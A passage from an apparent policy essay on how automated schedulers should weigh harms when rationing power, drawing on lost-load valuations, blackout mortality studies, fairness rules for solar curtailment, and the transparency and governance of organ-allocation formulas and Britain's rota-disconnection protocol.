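| Homes | 29.02 | 41.48 |
| Farms | 45.65 | 22.25 |
| Commercial businesses | 53.66 | 34.39 |
| Industrial businesses | 76.89 | 33.49 |
| Very large services | 12.70 | 33.10 |
| Very large industry | 142.22 | 12.22 |
| Mines | 42.38 | 10.63 |
| Metals | 23.94 | 5.38 |

A scheduler that cut power first where the estimated cost of an outage was lowest would have cut off homes third under the 2019 figures and last under the 2024 figures. Very large industry would have moved from last to third. Households had become willing to pay more to avoid outages and used less power, but the regulator warns that a different mix of businesses in the sample may also have changed the results. Only about 215 sites were large enough for the survey of very large users.

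Britain values lost electricity at a single figure for everybody, Ofgem's £16,000 per megawatt-hour. That is £22,600 in 2025 prices, according to Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025). *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, a new survey by the consultancy NERA for the network companies' association, put the value at £23,271. The two figures agree partly by luck. People now mind a short power cut less but also use less electricity, so the value per megawatt-hour has stayed about the same.

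A single figure for the cost of a power cut hides wide variation. In Electricity North West's *VoLL pilot report* (2017), households would pay about £1,700 per megawatt-hour to avoid a cut and small businesses £11,000. Asked instead how much compensation they would accept for one, households said £2,800 and small businesses £30,000. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Counting the cost* concludes that the value of lost load is a range that depends on when, where and for how long the power fails.

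The season matters too. NERA found that people mind a winter cut more than a summer one, but the value they place on each megawatt-hour lost is lower in winter because they use more power then. A scheduler that must free a fixed number of megawatts in winter is right to use the lower figure, since cutting off a street frees more power then. It therefore needs a figure for each season rather than a yearly average.

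### Using the prices where lives are at stake

In its survey, the Australian regulator capped the value a household could place on avoiding power cuts at A$32 a month, roughly the price of a backup system that would cover an hour-long cut. That is A$384 a year for two cuts, or A$192 for each, even if somebody in the house might die. The cap makes sense for a household that can buy the backup system, but for one that can't, it limits the recorded value to the price of equipment the household doesn't have.

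Economic Insight tried to add the harms of long power cuts to the British figure. In its worked example, a highly vulnerable household with an electric car loses power for five days, and the total harm is £2,304. That includes £140 for being unable to charge the car, £86 for spoiled food and £25 for the health risk of losing heating. The method also values the harm from a closed supermarket at £3,248 a day and from a closed pharmacy at £393, because it counts the time customers spend reaching another one. A scheduler that used these numbers as weights would give a supermarket about eight times the weight of a pharmacy.

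Economic Insight meant its figures to guide investment in storm-proofing, where the right order of magnitude is enough. The Australian regulator uses its values for similar purposes, though an earlier list of uses in the Australian Energy Council's *Can you put a price on customer reliability?* included "determining load shedding priorities". The values are poorly suited to that, because the regulator doesn't calculate them for planned or widespread cuts, and a rota disconnection is both. Consumer advocates also doubt the method. In its *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024), PIAC argues that a very short survey asks people to judge trade-offs too complex even for energy professionals.

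### Deaths after power cuts

Counting deaths would avoid pricing them through a survey, but the count is uncertain. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 lasted about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, and four of them involved fumes or fires from makeshift sources of heat, light or power.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. They trained statistical models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19, to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. In Spain, 167 more people died over three days than predicted (95 percent interval 28 to 300), 98 of them women over 84. In Portugal, the estimate was 6 more deaths, with an interval from 65 fewer to 73 more.

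Over a full week, Spain's excess deaths shrank to 72, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths to 319 more. Some of the dead may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. If so, a planner who counted years of life instead of lives would give those deaths little weight.

Spain's own monitoring system gave a similar but less certain figure. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with an interval from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. Of the 162 three-day periods they compared from six years, eleven had a larger excess. The blackout probably killed people beyond the confirmed cases, but the toll could be a few dozen or a few hundred.

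The August 2003 blackout in New York had a clearer effect on deaths. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 extra deaths, with deaths from disease rising by 25 percent (interval 12 to 41) and accidental deaths by 122 percent (28 to 287). Mortality stayed slightly raised for the rest of the month, which suggests that the blackout did more than bring deaths forward by a few days.

Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because after the same storm some lose power and others don't. In *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021) followed 54,095 residents in Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power had 25 percent higher odds of dying within seven days (confidence interval 5 to 48 percent). The researchers didn't know how long the outage lasted at most homes, and homes that lost power may have suffered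 more from the storm in other ways.

Official counts tend to miss such deaths. *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* estimates that 262 more Florida nursing home residents died within 30 days of the storm than in a comparable period of 2015. The official toll for the whole state was 123. The estimate covers all the storm's effects, not only the power cuts.

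A rough calculation shows how much deaths might add to a weight. Suppose Spanish users went without 20,000 megawatts for ten hours, or 200,000 megawatt-hours. The estimated 167 deaths would then be about one for every 1,200 megawatt-hours. If an official values a death at £2 million, deaths add about £1,700 to each megawatt-hour, which is small compared with NERA's £23,271.

However, the average is misleading because the danger is concentrated at particular addresses. Suppose cutting one circuit saves 5 megawatt-hours and has a one-in-ten chance of killing a resident. The risk of death alone comes to £40,000 per megawatt-hour, so the circuit should be weighted at nearly three times the national figure. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6 percent of New York households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods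 the share is nearly 17 percent. Those neighbourhoods also tend to be poorer, so their residents could offer less in a willingness-to-pay survey.

### Deaths after failed emergency calls

The evidence on communications is thinner. On 18 September 2025 a faulty network upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, blocked calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over 14 hours. Ordinary voice calls went through by another route, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. Of the 150 emergency calls that connected, 66 did so because the phones switched to a rival network, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

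Optus first linked four deaths to the failure and later two, on information from the police, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Dividing the two deaths by the 455 failed calls doesn't give a death rate for such calls, because nobody knows how many callers were in danger or whether the two people would have lived if their calls had connected.

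Even the link between one death and one outage can be disputed. An outage at Telstra, Australia's largest operator, affected more than 600 emergency calls on 8 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. Telstra then denied that there had been an active outage in the area where a person died in South Australia, according to SBS News' *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died* (2026). These reports concern faults, not rationing, so they give some idea of the harm a lost call can do but not of how often a scheduler would cause calls to be lost.

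### Why a user has no fixed weight

An outage does less harm to a service that has a working backup supply. Twelve residents of one Florida nursing home died after Hurricane Irma knocked out its air conditioning, and the state then required nursing homes to have emergency power and enough fuel to run air conditioning for 96 hours. A home that complies should get a lower weight when power is allocated, unless its generator fails to start. But lowering the weight also gives homes a reason to hide their generators.

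The harm also depends on how long a cut lasts. The surveys behind the British value of lost load covered cuts of up to four hours, and the Australian ones cover cuts of up to 12 hours. In the weighted sum, cutting one circuit for six hours counts the same as cutting six similar circuits for an hour each, but only the six-hour cut is dangerous to a patient whose medical equipment has a four-hour battery.

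Losses can also compound one another. In *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) compared death rates among 45,439 long-stay residents in Texas in the weeks before the 2021 freeze and two to five weeks after it. Nursing homes that lost only power or only water had no significant rise relative to homes that lost neither. In homes that lost both, weekly mortality was 0.60 percentage points higher (interval 0.04 to 1.16). The weekly death rate in unaffected homes was under half a percent. The interval is very wide, and the comparison leaves out deaths during the storm, but it suggests that losing both services can do more harm than the two losses taken separately.

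### Whether a life has a rate of exchange

Better data would ease these measurement problems, but people would still disagree about what to do with it. Suppose an operator knows the consequences of three possible cuts.

| Plan (invented example) | Chance that somebody dies | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | £50,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | £120,000 |
| C | 1 in 50 | £100,000 |

Plan A is better than Plan C on both risk of death and cost, so we can reject C without putting the two on one scale. Plan B lowers the chance of a death by 9 in 1,000 compared with A, but costs £70,000 more. That is about £7.8 million for each death avoided, and the choice between A and B depends on whether avoiding a death is worth that much.

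Some people hold that lives, health and property can be traded off at a set rate. They argue that everyone accepts small risks to save time or money. A government without a rate may spend £10 million to prevent one death in one place and refuse to spend £1 million to prevent one elsewhere. Moving the money would save ten people instead of one, so refusing to set a rate can lead to more deaths. The comparison with everyday risks is weak because people usually accept those risks for themselves, whereas a scheduler puts the risk on a patient and gives the savings to the neighbours.

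Others hold that the two kinds of loss are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure covers both. Suppose an official can't say whether A or B is worse. If the two were equally bad, adding £100 to the cost of B would make B worse. An official who still can't say which is worse after that addition has not found them equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this insensitivity to small changes as the mark of incommensurable options. A defender of rates can reply that the official is unsure what the rate is. Deaths and property can also be compared in at least some cases, since a likely death is plainly worse than a freezer of spoiled food.

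A third position is that lives and property can be compared, but not on a single scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. One way to apply this is to agree on a range of rates, say £1 million to £20 million for a life, and reject any plan that another plan beats at every rate in the range. That removes C but leaves A and B, and the operator can then take turns between them, draw lots or ask a person to decide.

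A strict order that puts lives before property also avoids a single scale. It favors B here, but it would require blacking out every factory in the country to lower somebody's risk of death by one in a billion. Hardly anyone accepts that, so supporters of a strict order have to add a threshold below which a risk no longer counts, and choosing that threshold requires comparing lives with property after all.

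### Whether a scheduler can avoid taking sides

An operator who picks A acts as if avoiding a death is worth at most £7.8 million, and one who picks B acts as if it is worth at least that, even if the software contains no such figures. Tossing a coin commits the operator to neither limit, but it still involves a value judgment, because anyone who puts a definite value above or below £7.8 million on avoiding a death would think one of the plans better and have no reason to toss.

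The other views set limits too. Ranking a hospital first gives even its car park infinite weight relative to homes. Under a priced menu, the danger to a patient counts only for as much as the household can pay. If swapping two turns in an equal rota would cost the neighbours £500 and lower a patient's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, keeping to the schedule sets a limit of £500,000 on the value of a life.

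These limits show which rates are consistent with a choice, not what anyone believes. An operator who has never heard of the patient has not put a price on the patient's life, although somebody did decide not to look for such patients. The limits from different decisions may also conflict. If the operator picks A one week and spends £15 million per death avoided the next, no single rate fits both decisions. Someone who thinks one rate should apply throughout will call that a mistake. Someone who thinks the harms are incommensurable may answer that the operator knew the second patient by name, which was a reason to treat that case differently. That answer is only as good as the reason, and an auditor who collects these limits can ask about specific decisions.

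### A rule that compares nobody

In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) make a proposal designed to work without comparing people. It deals with a surplus rather than a shortage. On sunny days, household solar panels can produce more than the local wires can carry, and the operator has to order some of them to produce less. They assume that each household can compare its own outcomes, but that nobody can say whether a kilowatt matters more to one household than to another.

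On that assumption, a classic result by Amartya Sen and others rules out any general formula for ranking the outcomes that also meets a few basic conditions. One condition is that the ranking of two outcomes depends on nothing but those two. Matt and colleagues relax it by giving each household two reference points, a fallback that it can count on and a best case that it would enjoy if it had the wires to itself. The rule, which Kalai and Smorodinsky published in 1975, moves every household the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its best case, and makes that fraction as large as the wires allow:

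fraction = (what the household gets − its fallback) ÷ (its best case − its fallback)

The fraction stays the same if one household changes the unit in which it measures its benefit, so the rule needs no exchange rate between households. The rule also protects investment, because a household never ends up with less when an improvement raises its best case and leaves everybody else's the same. A well-known alternative, maximising the product of everyone's gains, does not guarantee this.

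Someone still has to choose the reference points. Suppose two houses share a wire that can carry away 4.5 kilowatts. The first house has panels that could produce 10 kilowatts, and it uses 2 itself. The second could produce 5 and uses 4.

| Reference points (invented example) | First house may produce | Second house may produce |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback: nothing. Best case: full output | 7 kW | 3.5 kW |
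| Fallback: own use. Best case: full output | 6 kW | 4.5 kW |
| Fallback: own use. Best case: own use plus the same export allowance for each | 5.5 kW | 5 kW |
| Fallback: full output less the same cut for each. Best case: full output | 7.75 kW | 2.75 kW |

In the first and last rows, the second house has to buy electricity while its own panels are held back. Matt and colleagues show that all four versions match schemes engineers had already proposed as fair, so the old disagreement about fairness was about reference points. They openly present the choice of reference point as the designer's decision about what each household is entitled to, and argue that entitlements are easier to explain and defend than a fairness index. This is an advantage because people can argue about whether a household has a right to use its own solar power without discussing formulas.

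The same rule reproduces two of the results for the invented town. If every user's fallback is nothing and its best case is full demand, each gets 70 percent of its demand, as under an equal share for all. If the fallback for the hospital, the waterworks and the phones is their full demand, the homes and the data centre each get 60 percent, as under an equal share outside a protected list. Choosing the fallback is therefore the same judgment as writing the protected list.

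Applying the rule to power cuts also requires assuming that half the power brings half the benefit. Matt and colleagues make this assumption when they measure each household's benefit by the solar power it generates. It is roughly right for selling solar power but wrong for equipment that needs a minimum supply. A designer can include the minimum in the fallback, but only after finding out who needs it. It must also be possible to meet every fallback at once, so in a deep enough shortage the rule fails, just as a protected list does.

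## Should the weights be public, and who should set them?

Somebody has to choose the numbers a scheduler uses to compare harms, whether they are weights, prices, tiers or the fallbacks in the rule for solar panels. People who disagree about the right numbers may still agree on a fair way to choose them. They have to settle whether the choice should be public and who should make it.

### The case for openness

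The best-known account of a fair procedure comes from medicine. Some countries with national health systems first appointed commissions to write principles for settling rationing disputes, but the principles were too general to decide cases. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, concluded that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about matters such as how much priority the worst-off deserve, so a health system should look for a process they can all accept. Daniels and Sabin (2008) updated the argument in *Accountability for reasonableness* and listed four conditions for such a process. The right-hand column applies them to the invented town.

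| Condition | What it requires | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decisions and the grounds for them | The company publishes that the data centre outranks homes, and that the reason is the ambulance dispatch software it hosts |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as bearing on the matter | "The pumps supply the hospital" counts, while "the owner threatened to leave town" does not |
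| Revision and appeal | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | Residents with breathing equipment can show that the company has undercounted them |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold | A regulator can penalise a company that ignores the residents |

Daniels writes, "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". Nobody should have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the grounds for it. Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to notice. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, a survey of hospital doctors, found that some rationed care without a public rule, and that doctors in training and doctors at academic hospitals did so more often. A patient's chance of getting scarce care may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty.

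Daniels and Sabin report that health systems in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden apply the framework, and that it influenced NICE, the body that advises Britain's health service on which treatments to pay for.

A scheduler needs more openness in advance than Daniels asked of hospital committees. He placed the framework between explicit rationing, which states its principles beforehand, and implicit rationing, which leaves them unstated. A committee can work out its reasons as cases arrive, but a relay or an optimiser needs its numbers before the first shortage. A company that wants to meet the publicity condition therefore has to publish those numbers, or at least the ranking they produce, before it has seen how they work in practice. It can still revise its reasons between shortages.

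Critics object most to the second condition. According to *The ethical canary*, a paper on how health systems set priorities, they complain that "relevant" is too vague to apply and that the framework shuts out some kinds of reason, such as religious ones. Battisti and Mannelli (2025) propose in *Who decides who goes first?* that a relevant reason must at least be general and impartial, rest on clearly stated assumptions, contain no logical fallacy and not contradict the evidence. This standard would exclude the data centre owner's threat, but "save the most lives" and "give everyone an equal turn" both meet it. The conditions can therefore remove bad reasons, but someone still has to choose between the main views on how to share a shortage.

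### The case for reticence

The classic argument against making the weights public comes from *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt. They say a society first decides how much of a scarce good to produce, such as how many dialysis machines to buy, and then decides who gets it. Both decisions can let people die whom more money would have saved, even though the society professes to hold life beyond price. If officials state openly how they trade lives against money, or one life against another, they damage that belief, and people may then treat one another worse in other matters too. Societies therefore often prefer methods that hide the trade, such as a jury, which can decide a case without giving reasons or publicly setting a price on anything.

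According to a Kirkus review from the book's year of publication, *Tragic Choices* finds that markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom each fail in turn as methods of allocation, and that societies cycle between them as people notice which value the current method sacrifices.

Chinitz (2014), in *Governing the allocation of scarce resources*, attributes the silence about rationing to nobody wanting to "play God". Chinitz recalls a 1980s account of how Britain quietly denied dialysis to patients over 65, while the United States rationed care through lack of insurance.

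The Seattle dialysis committee of the 1960s shows that making these choices openly is honest but painful. According to *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, a Russell Sage Foundation interview with a scholar of algorithms and public policy, Dr. Belding Scribner had only four dialysis machines. He believed doctors were experts on medicine but not the only experts on ethics, so he let lay people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, make the final choice of patients. When the public learned how they chose, the backlash shut the committee down. In the early 1970s a patient underwent dialysis in front of members of Congress and visibly recovered over several hours. Congress then agreed to pay for dialysis for everyone who needed it.

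Supporters of openness can claim this as a success, because people who saw the rationing decided to end it. The same could happen with electricity if voters saw a list of who would lose power and chose to pay for more power stations. But money cannot expand a grid on the evening of a shortage as quickly as it could buy dialysis machines.

Robinson takes a middle position. He says numbers can work as a "moral anesthetic" because it is easier to say that one patient had a higher score than to say that the patient's life was worth more. Many scholars see only harm in this, but Robinson thinks a number can help people act when every choice is terrible.

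The argument for keeping reasons private is weaker for machines than for juries and doctors. A jury that gives no reasons has at least heard the case, and a doctor who rations quietly has seen the patient, but a scheduler with secret weights makes its trade-offs without any such contact with the people affected. If the town's company keeps its weights secret, the secrecy benefits those the weights already favour, and those who lose cannot find out that a different setting would have spared them.

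### Gaming published rules

Users who know the rules can also exploit them. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles gave false answers to get a better score. Professionals also respond to published rules. In 2018 the United States gave higher priority for donor hearts to patients on certain temporary heart pumps, and doctors began to use those pumps much more often. Some of those patients surely needed them, but the rule also gave doctors a reason to choose the pump.

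In a power shortage, users can game the allocation only through facts they control. A factory cannot easily fake its consumption, because the power company meters it, but it can describe an ordinary workshop as critical or conceal a generator. Das describes work on checking people's claims afterwards, so that they do better by being honest. If a false claim is worth £50,000 to a firm and an inspector checks one claim in ten, a fine above £500,000 makes the expected penalty larger than the gain.

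Keeping the weights secret protects against gaming less well than it seems to. A large company can work out most of the rule by hiring former grid engineers and watching who loses power in each shortage, but a household on the same circuit cannot, so only the users best able to exploit the rule would know it. Where a fact is hard to check and knowing the rule in advance would reward lying, the company allocating the resource can publish the criteria and the reasons but withhold the exact threshold that triggers an inspection.

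### Britain's withheld text

Britain's new protocol for rotating power cuts at about eight hours' notice tests the argument that security requires secrecy. Ofgem's *Grid Code GC0176 Authority decision* (2026) explains that, because of security risks, only relevant industry parties get the full text and the public gets a redacted summary. NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026) cites national security. When a working group member asked why the public could not see everything, NESO answered that the danger lay in the details of how it instructs the network companies. Even the notices sent to electricity traders during an emergency will be summaries.

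The danger is plausible, because somebody who knew exactly how a control room orders a disconnection might forge an order or time an attack for when the companies had used up their reserves. Procedures can be kept secret without hiding priorities, and the kinds of protected site, the block letters and the order of the cuts are already public. But Ofgem's decision does not identify the four blocks reserved for sudden cuts, and a patient who uses breathing equipment has good reason to want to know which they are.

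When some of the text has to stay secret, it matters more who reads all of it. Seven of the working group's eight members came from organisations that also sat on the industry group where NESO had developed the protocol. The working group's consultation drew six replies, from a generator, a system operator and four network companies. A later consultation drew four. The working group had instructions to consider whether everyone potentially affected had a chance to take part, and NESO responded by approaching the smaller independent network companies. The report records no reply from a patients' or consumers' organisation.

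NESO had kept control of future changes to the protocol, but one member argued that the regulator should have to approve them, partly because of how they would affect customers in a real emergency. NESO agreed. It also agreed to review the protocol every five years instead of every two, after another member said every two years was too often.

It would be better for NESO to publish the criteria for protection, the order of the cuts, the number of customers in each group and the reasons for all of these. It could withhold switching instructions and the addresses of protected sites, but let a few representatives of patients and consumers read the full text under a duty of confidence.

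### How Americans rewrote the rule for kidneys

Organ transplantation offers the best evidence on what happens when people write the weights down and argue about them. About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and dialysis is a poor substitute, since a fifth of patients die within their first year on it. When a donor's kidney becomes available, software ranks the people who could receive it. The law requires the system to use medical criteria, but many patients could benefit from each kidney, so those criteria alone cannot determine who gets it.

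Robinson describes the redesign of the kidney allocation rule in *Voices in the Code*. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, public officials and advocates took part between 2004 and 2014, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's page for the book. Their first plan was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Many doctors liked it because it counted every year of life the same, whoever lived it.

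The planners dropped the proposal after people objected at public meetings that it would shut out many older patients almost completely. It would also have hurt people who were already sicker because of poor medical care. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among white Americans, and high blood pressure, diabetes and unequal access to care explain much of the difference.

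Under the compromise, the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of adult patients likely to live longest, and other patients still have a chance at the rest. Waiting time counts from the day a patient starts dialysis, even if a hospital lists the patient years later. The new algorithm replaced the old one on 4 December 2014, according to Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a talk by Robinson. In its first years, Black patients and people who had spent a decade on dialysis received a larger share of transplants than before. Part of this increase was a one-off effect of clearing a backlog of patients who had missed out under the old rule.

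Robinson admires the result, though he calls it imperfect, because nobody got exactly what they wanted but everybody could live with it until the next revision. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) similarly credits public input and transparency for the overhaul. The history supports the modest claim that openness exposed an effect the doctors' formula would have had and led the planners to change it. It cannot show that a closed process would have done worse, and few other rationed goods have a community as organised as these patients and surgeons to argue over the rule.

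The debate also left out parts of the system. Robinson points out that the algorithm ranks only people on the waiting list, and many patients face barriers to joining it. The debate also did not cover a laboratory formula that affected the ranking, even though the formula's adjustment for race had never been secret. Laboratories estimated kidney function from creatinine in the blood and then raised the estimate for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. Black patients who had not started dialysis therefore qualified for waiting time later than white patients with the same test results. The transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022 and from January 2023 required hospitals to restore the waiting time that patients had lost.

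### Turning opinions into points for lungs

The same network went further with lungs and asked people directly how much each consideration should count. It used pairwise comparison, in which participants see two goals at a time and say which matters more and by how much. Most people find this easier than dividing 100 points among many goals.

Suppose one participant says that urgency matters 2 times as much as survival after the transplant, that survival matters 3 times as much as avoiding long journeys for the organ, and that urgency matters 4 times as much as avoiding journeys. A standard way to turn the answers into weights is to multiply each goal's three ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself, and take the cube root:

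urgency: ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2.00

survival: ∛(½ × 1 × 3) = 1.14

journeys: ∛(¼ × ⅓ × 1) = 0.44

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives weights of about 56, 32 and 12 percent. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because 2 × 3 is 6 and the participant said 4. The method spreads small inconsistencies across all the weights, and analysts can measure them and set aside badly inconsistent answers.

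The network opened its exercise to transplant professionals, patients and the public. Its lung committee then considered the answers alongside computer simulations of how different weights would change who received a lung. The score that came into use in March 2023 gives each patient up to 100 points:

| What earns points | Most points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying soon without a transplant | 25 |
| Chance of surviving five years after a transplant | 25 |
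| Being under 18 (20 points) or having once donated an organ (5) | 25 |
| Blood type, height or immune system that makes a match hard to find | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

The 2005 score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant. The new score gives them equal weight and uses five-year survival instead of one-year survival. Anyone can see these changes and object to them.

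The percentages still don't show how much each factor matters in practice, because that depends on how widely patients differ on it. Suppose most adults on the list score between 1 and 4 of the 25 points for urgency, because few of them are about to die. Urgency then separates most pairs of adults by at most 3 points, less than the 5 available for blood type. Every patient under 18 gets all 20 points for youth. A participant who said that urgency and youth matter about equally might be surprised by the resulting ranking.

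Early monitoring showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, although the supply of usable lungs was also growing. It also showed that patients with type O blood were getting fewer lungs than before. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The network changed the points for blood type in September 2023, about six months after the score came into use.

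### A published formula that disadvantaged the young

Publishing a formula does not guarantee that anybody sees what it does. Until 2018, British doctors at each transplant centre generally chose which of their patients got a donated liver. The health service then introduced a national score, partly to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and published the formula. The software estimates how much of the next five years each patient would survive with the liver and without it, and offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference.

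Suppose a woman of 30 would live 3 of the next five years without the liver and 4.6 with it, a gain of 1.6 years. A man of 62 would live 1.2 of those years without it and 4.2 with it, a gain of 3, so he gets the liver. Now suppose the score counted all future years, and the woman could expect 30 years with the transplant and 4 without, while the man could expect 14 with it and 1.2 without. She would gain 26 years and he would gain 12.8, so she would get the liver.

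The five-year limit works like the ceiling on years of life in the earlier ventilator example. Patients and computer scientists argued in 2023 and 2024 that the score left younger patients waiting, sometimes until they were very ill, because it could rarely assign them a large benefit.

The limit is defensible. Predictions beyond five years rest on less data, and a score that counted whole lifetimes would push older patients to the back of the queue, as the first American kidney plan would have done. But the limit looks like a technical detail about forecasting, and it had a large effect on which age groups got livers. Anyone could have found it in the formula, but to see its effect they would have had to calculate scores for typical patients of different ages.

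A power company that published only its weights would leave the public in a similar position. In the town, a $200 change in one price moved most of the cuts, and nobody could guess that from a list of prices. The company should also publish worked cases, such as who would lose power if the town were short of 10, 30 or 50 megawatts.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes requiring institutions to publish their priorities in a standard machine-readable file. A police force, for example, might give violent crime a weight of 10 and minor offences a weight of 1. Buyers could then test rival products against these priorities before choosing. The idea suits a city that is buying a scheduler, though nobody has tried it on one.

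### Who should set the weights

Battisti and Mannelli consider who should set the criteria for allocating scarce medical care. They reject the doctor at the bedside, who may decide by personal values or emotion and so treat similar patients differently. They also reject a team of doctors, who can agree on a criterion and publish it but lack the training in ethics, law and economics to justify it fully. A wider team of experts could justify its choice, but expertise cannot settle disagreements about values, and nobody elected the experts. Battisti and Mannelli would therefore give the final decision to one or more political representatives, for example three from the governing majority and two from the opposition. Experts would advise them but not vote.

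Power engineers correspond to the doctors. Only they can say which circuits can be switched separately, which lines are close to overheating and how much changing a weight alters the cuts. But they have no mandate to decide whose loss counts more, and their employers have interests of their own. While the British working group was drafting the protocol, several network companies complained that using it, though it would benefit society, could expose them to penalties for missing their licence targets. The regulator changed its guidance in April 2026 to remove the problem.

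Regulators can consult, compel and enforce, but they often have to judge a proposal by tests that leave out the main issue. The panel that recommended the British protocol scored it against five objectives: an efficient and coordinated system, competition, security of supply, compliance with the law and the smooth running of the code. None mentions fairness between customers or the safety of patients at home. Ofgem's strongest reason for approving the protocol was that it spreads cuts more fairly, but Ofgem had to present this as a gain in efficiency and coordination. Ofgem has wider legal duties than the panel, but anyone who read only the votes would have thought the question was technical.

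Legislators have the mandate that engineers and regulators lack. Battisti and Mannelli add that letting politicians set the priorities would be consistent, because they already decide how much to spend on health and on schools, which is as much a matter of values as deciding which patients go first. They argue that technical detail need not rule politicians out, because politicians can understand a choice such as whether younger patients should go before older ones, and experts can explain the rest. They also argue that the law, the evidence and advisers limit a politician's ability to make a disastrous choice.

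Letting politicians set the weights is less reassuring for power cuts than for hospitals. A politician who writes a rule for intensive care does not know which voters will fall ill, but anyone can see which district a circuit serves. Legislators should therefore set priorities for kinds of use, such as water pumping or home medical equipment, and leave the choice of circuits to a body that no constituency can vote out. Texas did roughly this when it protected its gas facilities after the 2021 freeze.

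Having panels of ordinary citizens set the weights would involve people whom no company or party has chosen. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, find the case for such panels weaker than their popularity suggests. Members can notice things that experts, who tend to think alike, overlook. But nobody elects the members, most panels get little press coverage, and no evidence yet shows that they reliably improve decisions. When Oregon consulted the public in the late 1980s on which treatments its health programme for poorer residents should cover, vasectomies ranked above hip replacements. Panels may also contradict earlier policy because they know less about it than officials do. One common format, with 10 to 25 people meeting over several weekends, costs between £30,000 and £100,000.

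That cost is small compared with the cost of a blackout, so it is not a strong objection here. A better objection comes from Hutton Ferris and Kniess, who think officials often learn more by asking the people a policy affects than by asking a random sample. Twenty randomly chosen citizens might include nobody with a ventilator at home, whereas a patients' group could quickly explain how long the batteries last. If lay people join a committee, one is too few. Daniels cites a study in which three lay members of a cancer committee were more effective than the single lay member of a heart committee.

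Software could gather the views of many more people. Das describes a system in which people build models of their own views, and the system uses those models to cast votes on each allocation. Another method estimates the weights for kidney patients from the public's stated preferences. Such methods can also reproduce people's prejudices, as the Seattle committee's choices did. A public vote on weights therefore needs limits that it cannot override, such as a ban on counting race or wealth.

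The public and the affected patients can say which losses they find unacceptable, engineers can calculate who loses under each set of weights, and a regulator can publish those views and calculations. An elected body should set the weights, because it is the only one of these groups that voters can remove for choosing badly.

### Whether a slow process suits a fast system

Reform modelled on organ allocation is slow. The kidney algorithm took a decade, and the British protocol took 21 months to come into force after it was proposed, even though nearly everyone supported it. By contrast, a mobile cell's users change every minute, and a data centre takes on new customers every day.

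Weights can be debated in advance even when the claims on a resource keep changing. The waiting list for kidneys changes daily, but the transplant network debates its formula once and the software applies it to whoever is on the list when a kidney arrives. A mobile operator could likewise debate at length how much a heart trace counts against a football stream, and its scheduler could apply the answer to each new connection in a fraction of a second. The operator would also need a reliable way to tell which connection carries a heart trace, which the debate cannot provide.

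Slow debate fails when a new kind of use appears or an existing one changes. If reviews happen every five years, a data centre that trained chatbots last year and now runs ambulance dispatch could keep its old priority for years. The rules should therefore allow a quick provisional decision on new or changed uses, which expires unless the slower process confirms it.

Retraining a learned scheduler can change who goes without even if the reward and its weights stay the same. An elected body that approved the weights would not have approved the new result. The operator could rerun the published test cases after each update and send the update back for approval if any group of users loses noticeably more than before. The correction for type O patients shows that an open process can fix a problem within months when somebody monitors the results and has the authority to change the points.

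## How an automated allocation can be challenged and audited

Even if an elected body approves a scheduler's weights, the people who lose electricity may have no way to find out whether the scheduler followed those weights. They need contestability, the ability to challenge a decision or a rule and have somebody review and change it.

People write the rule for an automated allocation months before a machine applies it in seconds, and the machine will apply it again in the next shortage. People can therefore challenge and audit the rule, though operators can reasonably doubt this, since a relay cannot wait for a hearing and an appeal cannot undo an outage. Those affected can challenge the rule before it takes effect, limits can interrupt it during a long shortage, and people can use records afterwards to see what needs to change.

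### Before the next shortage

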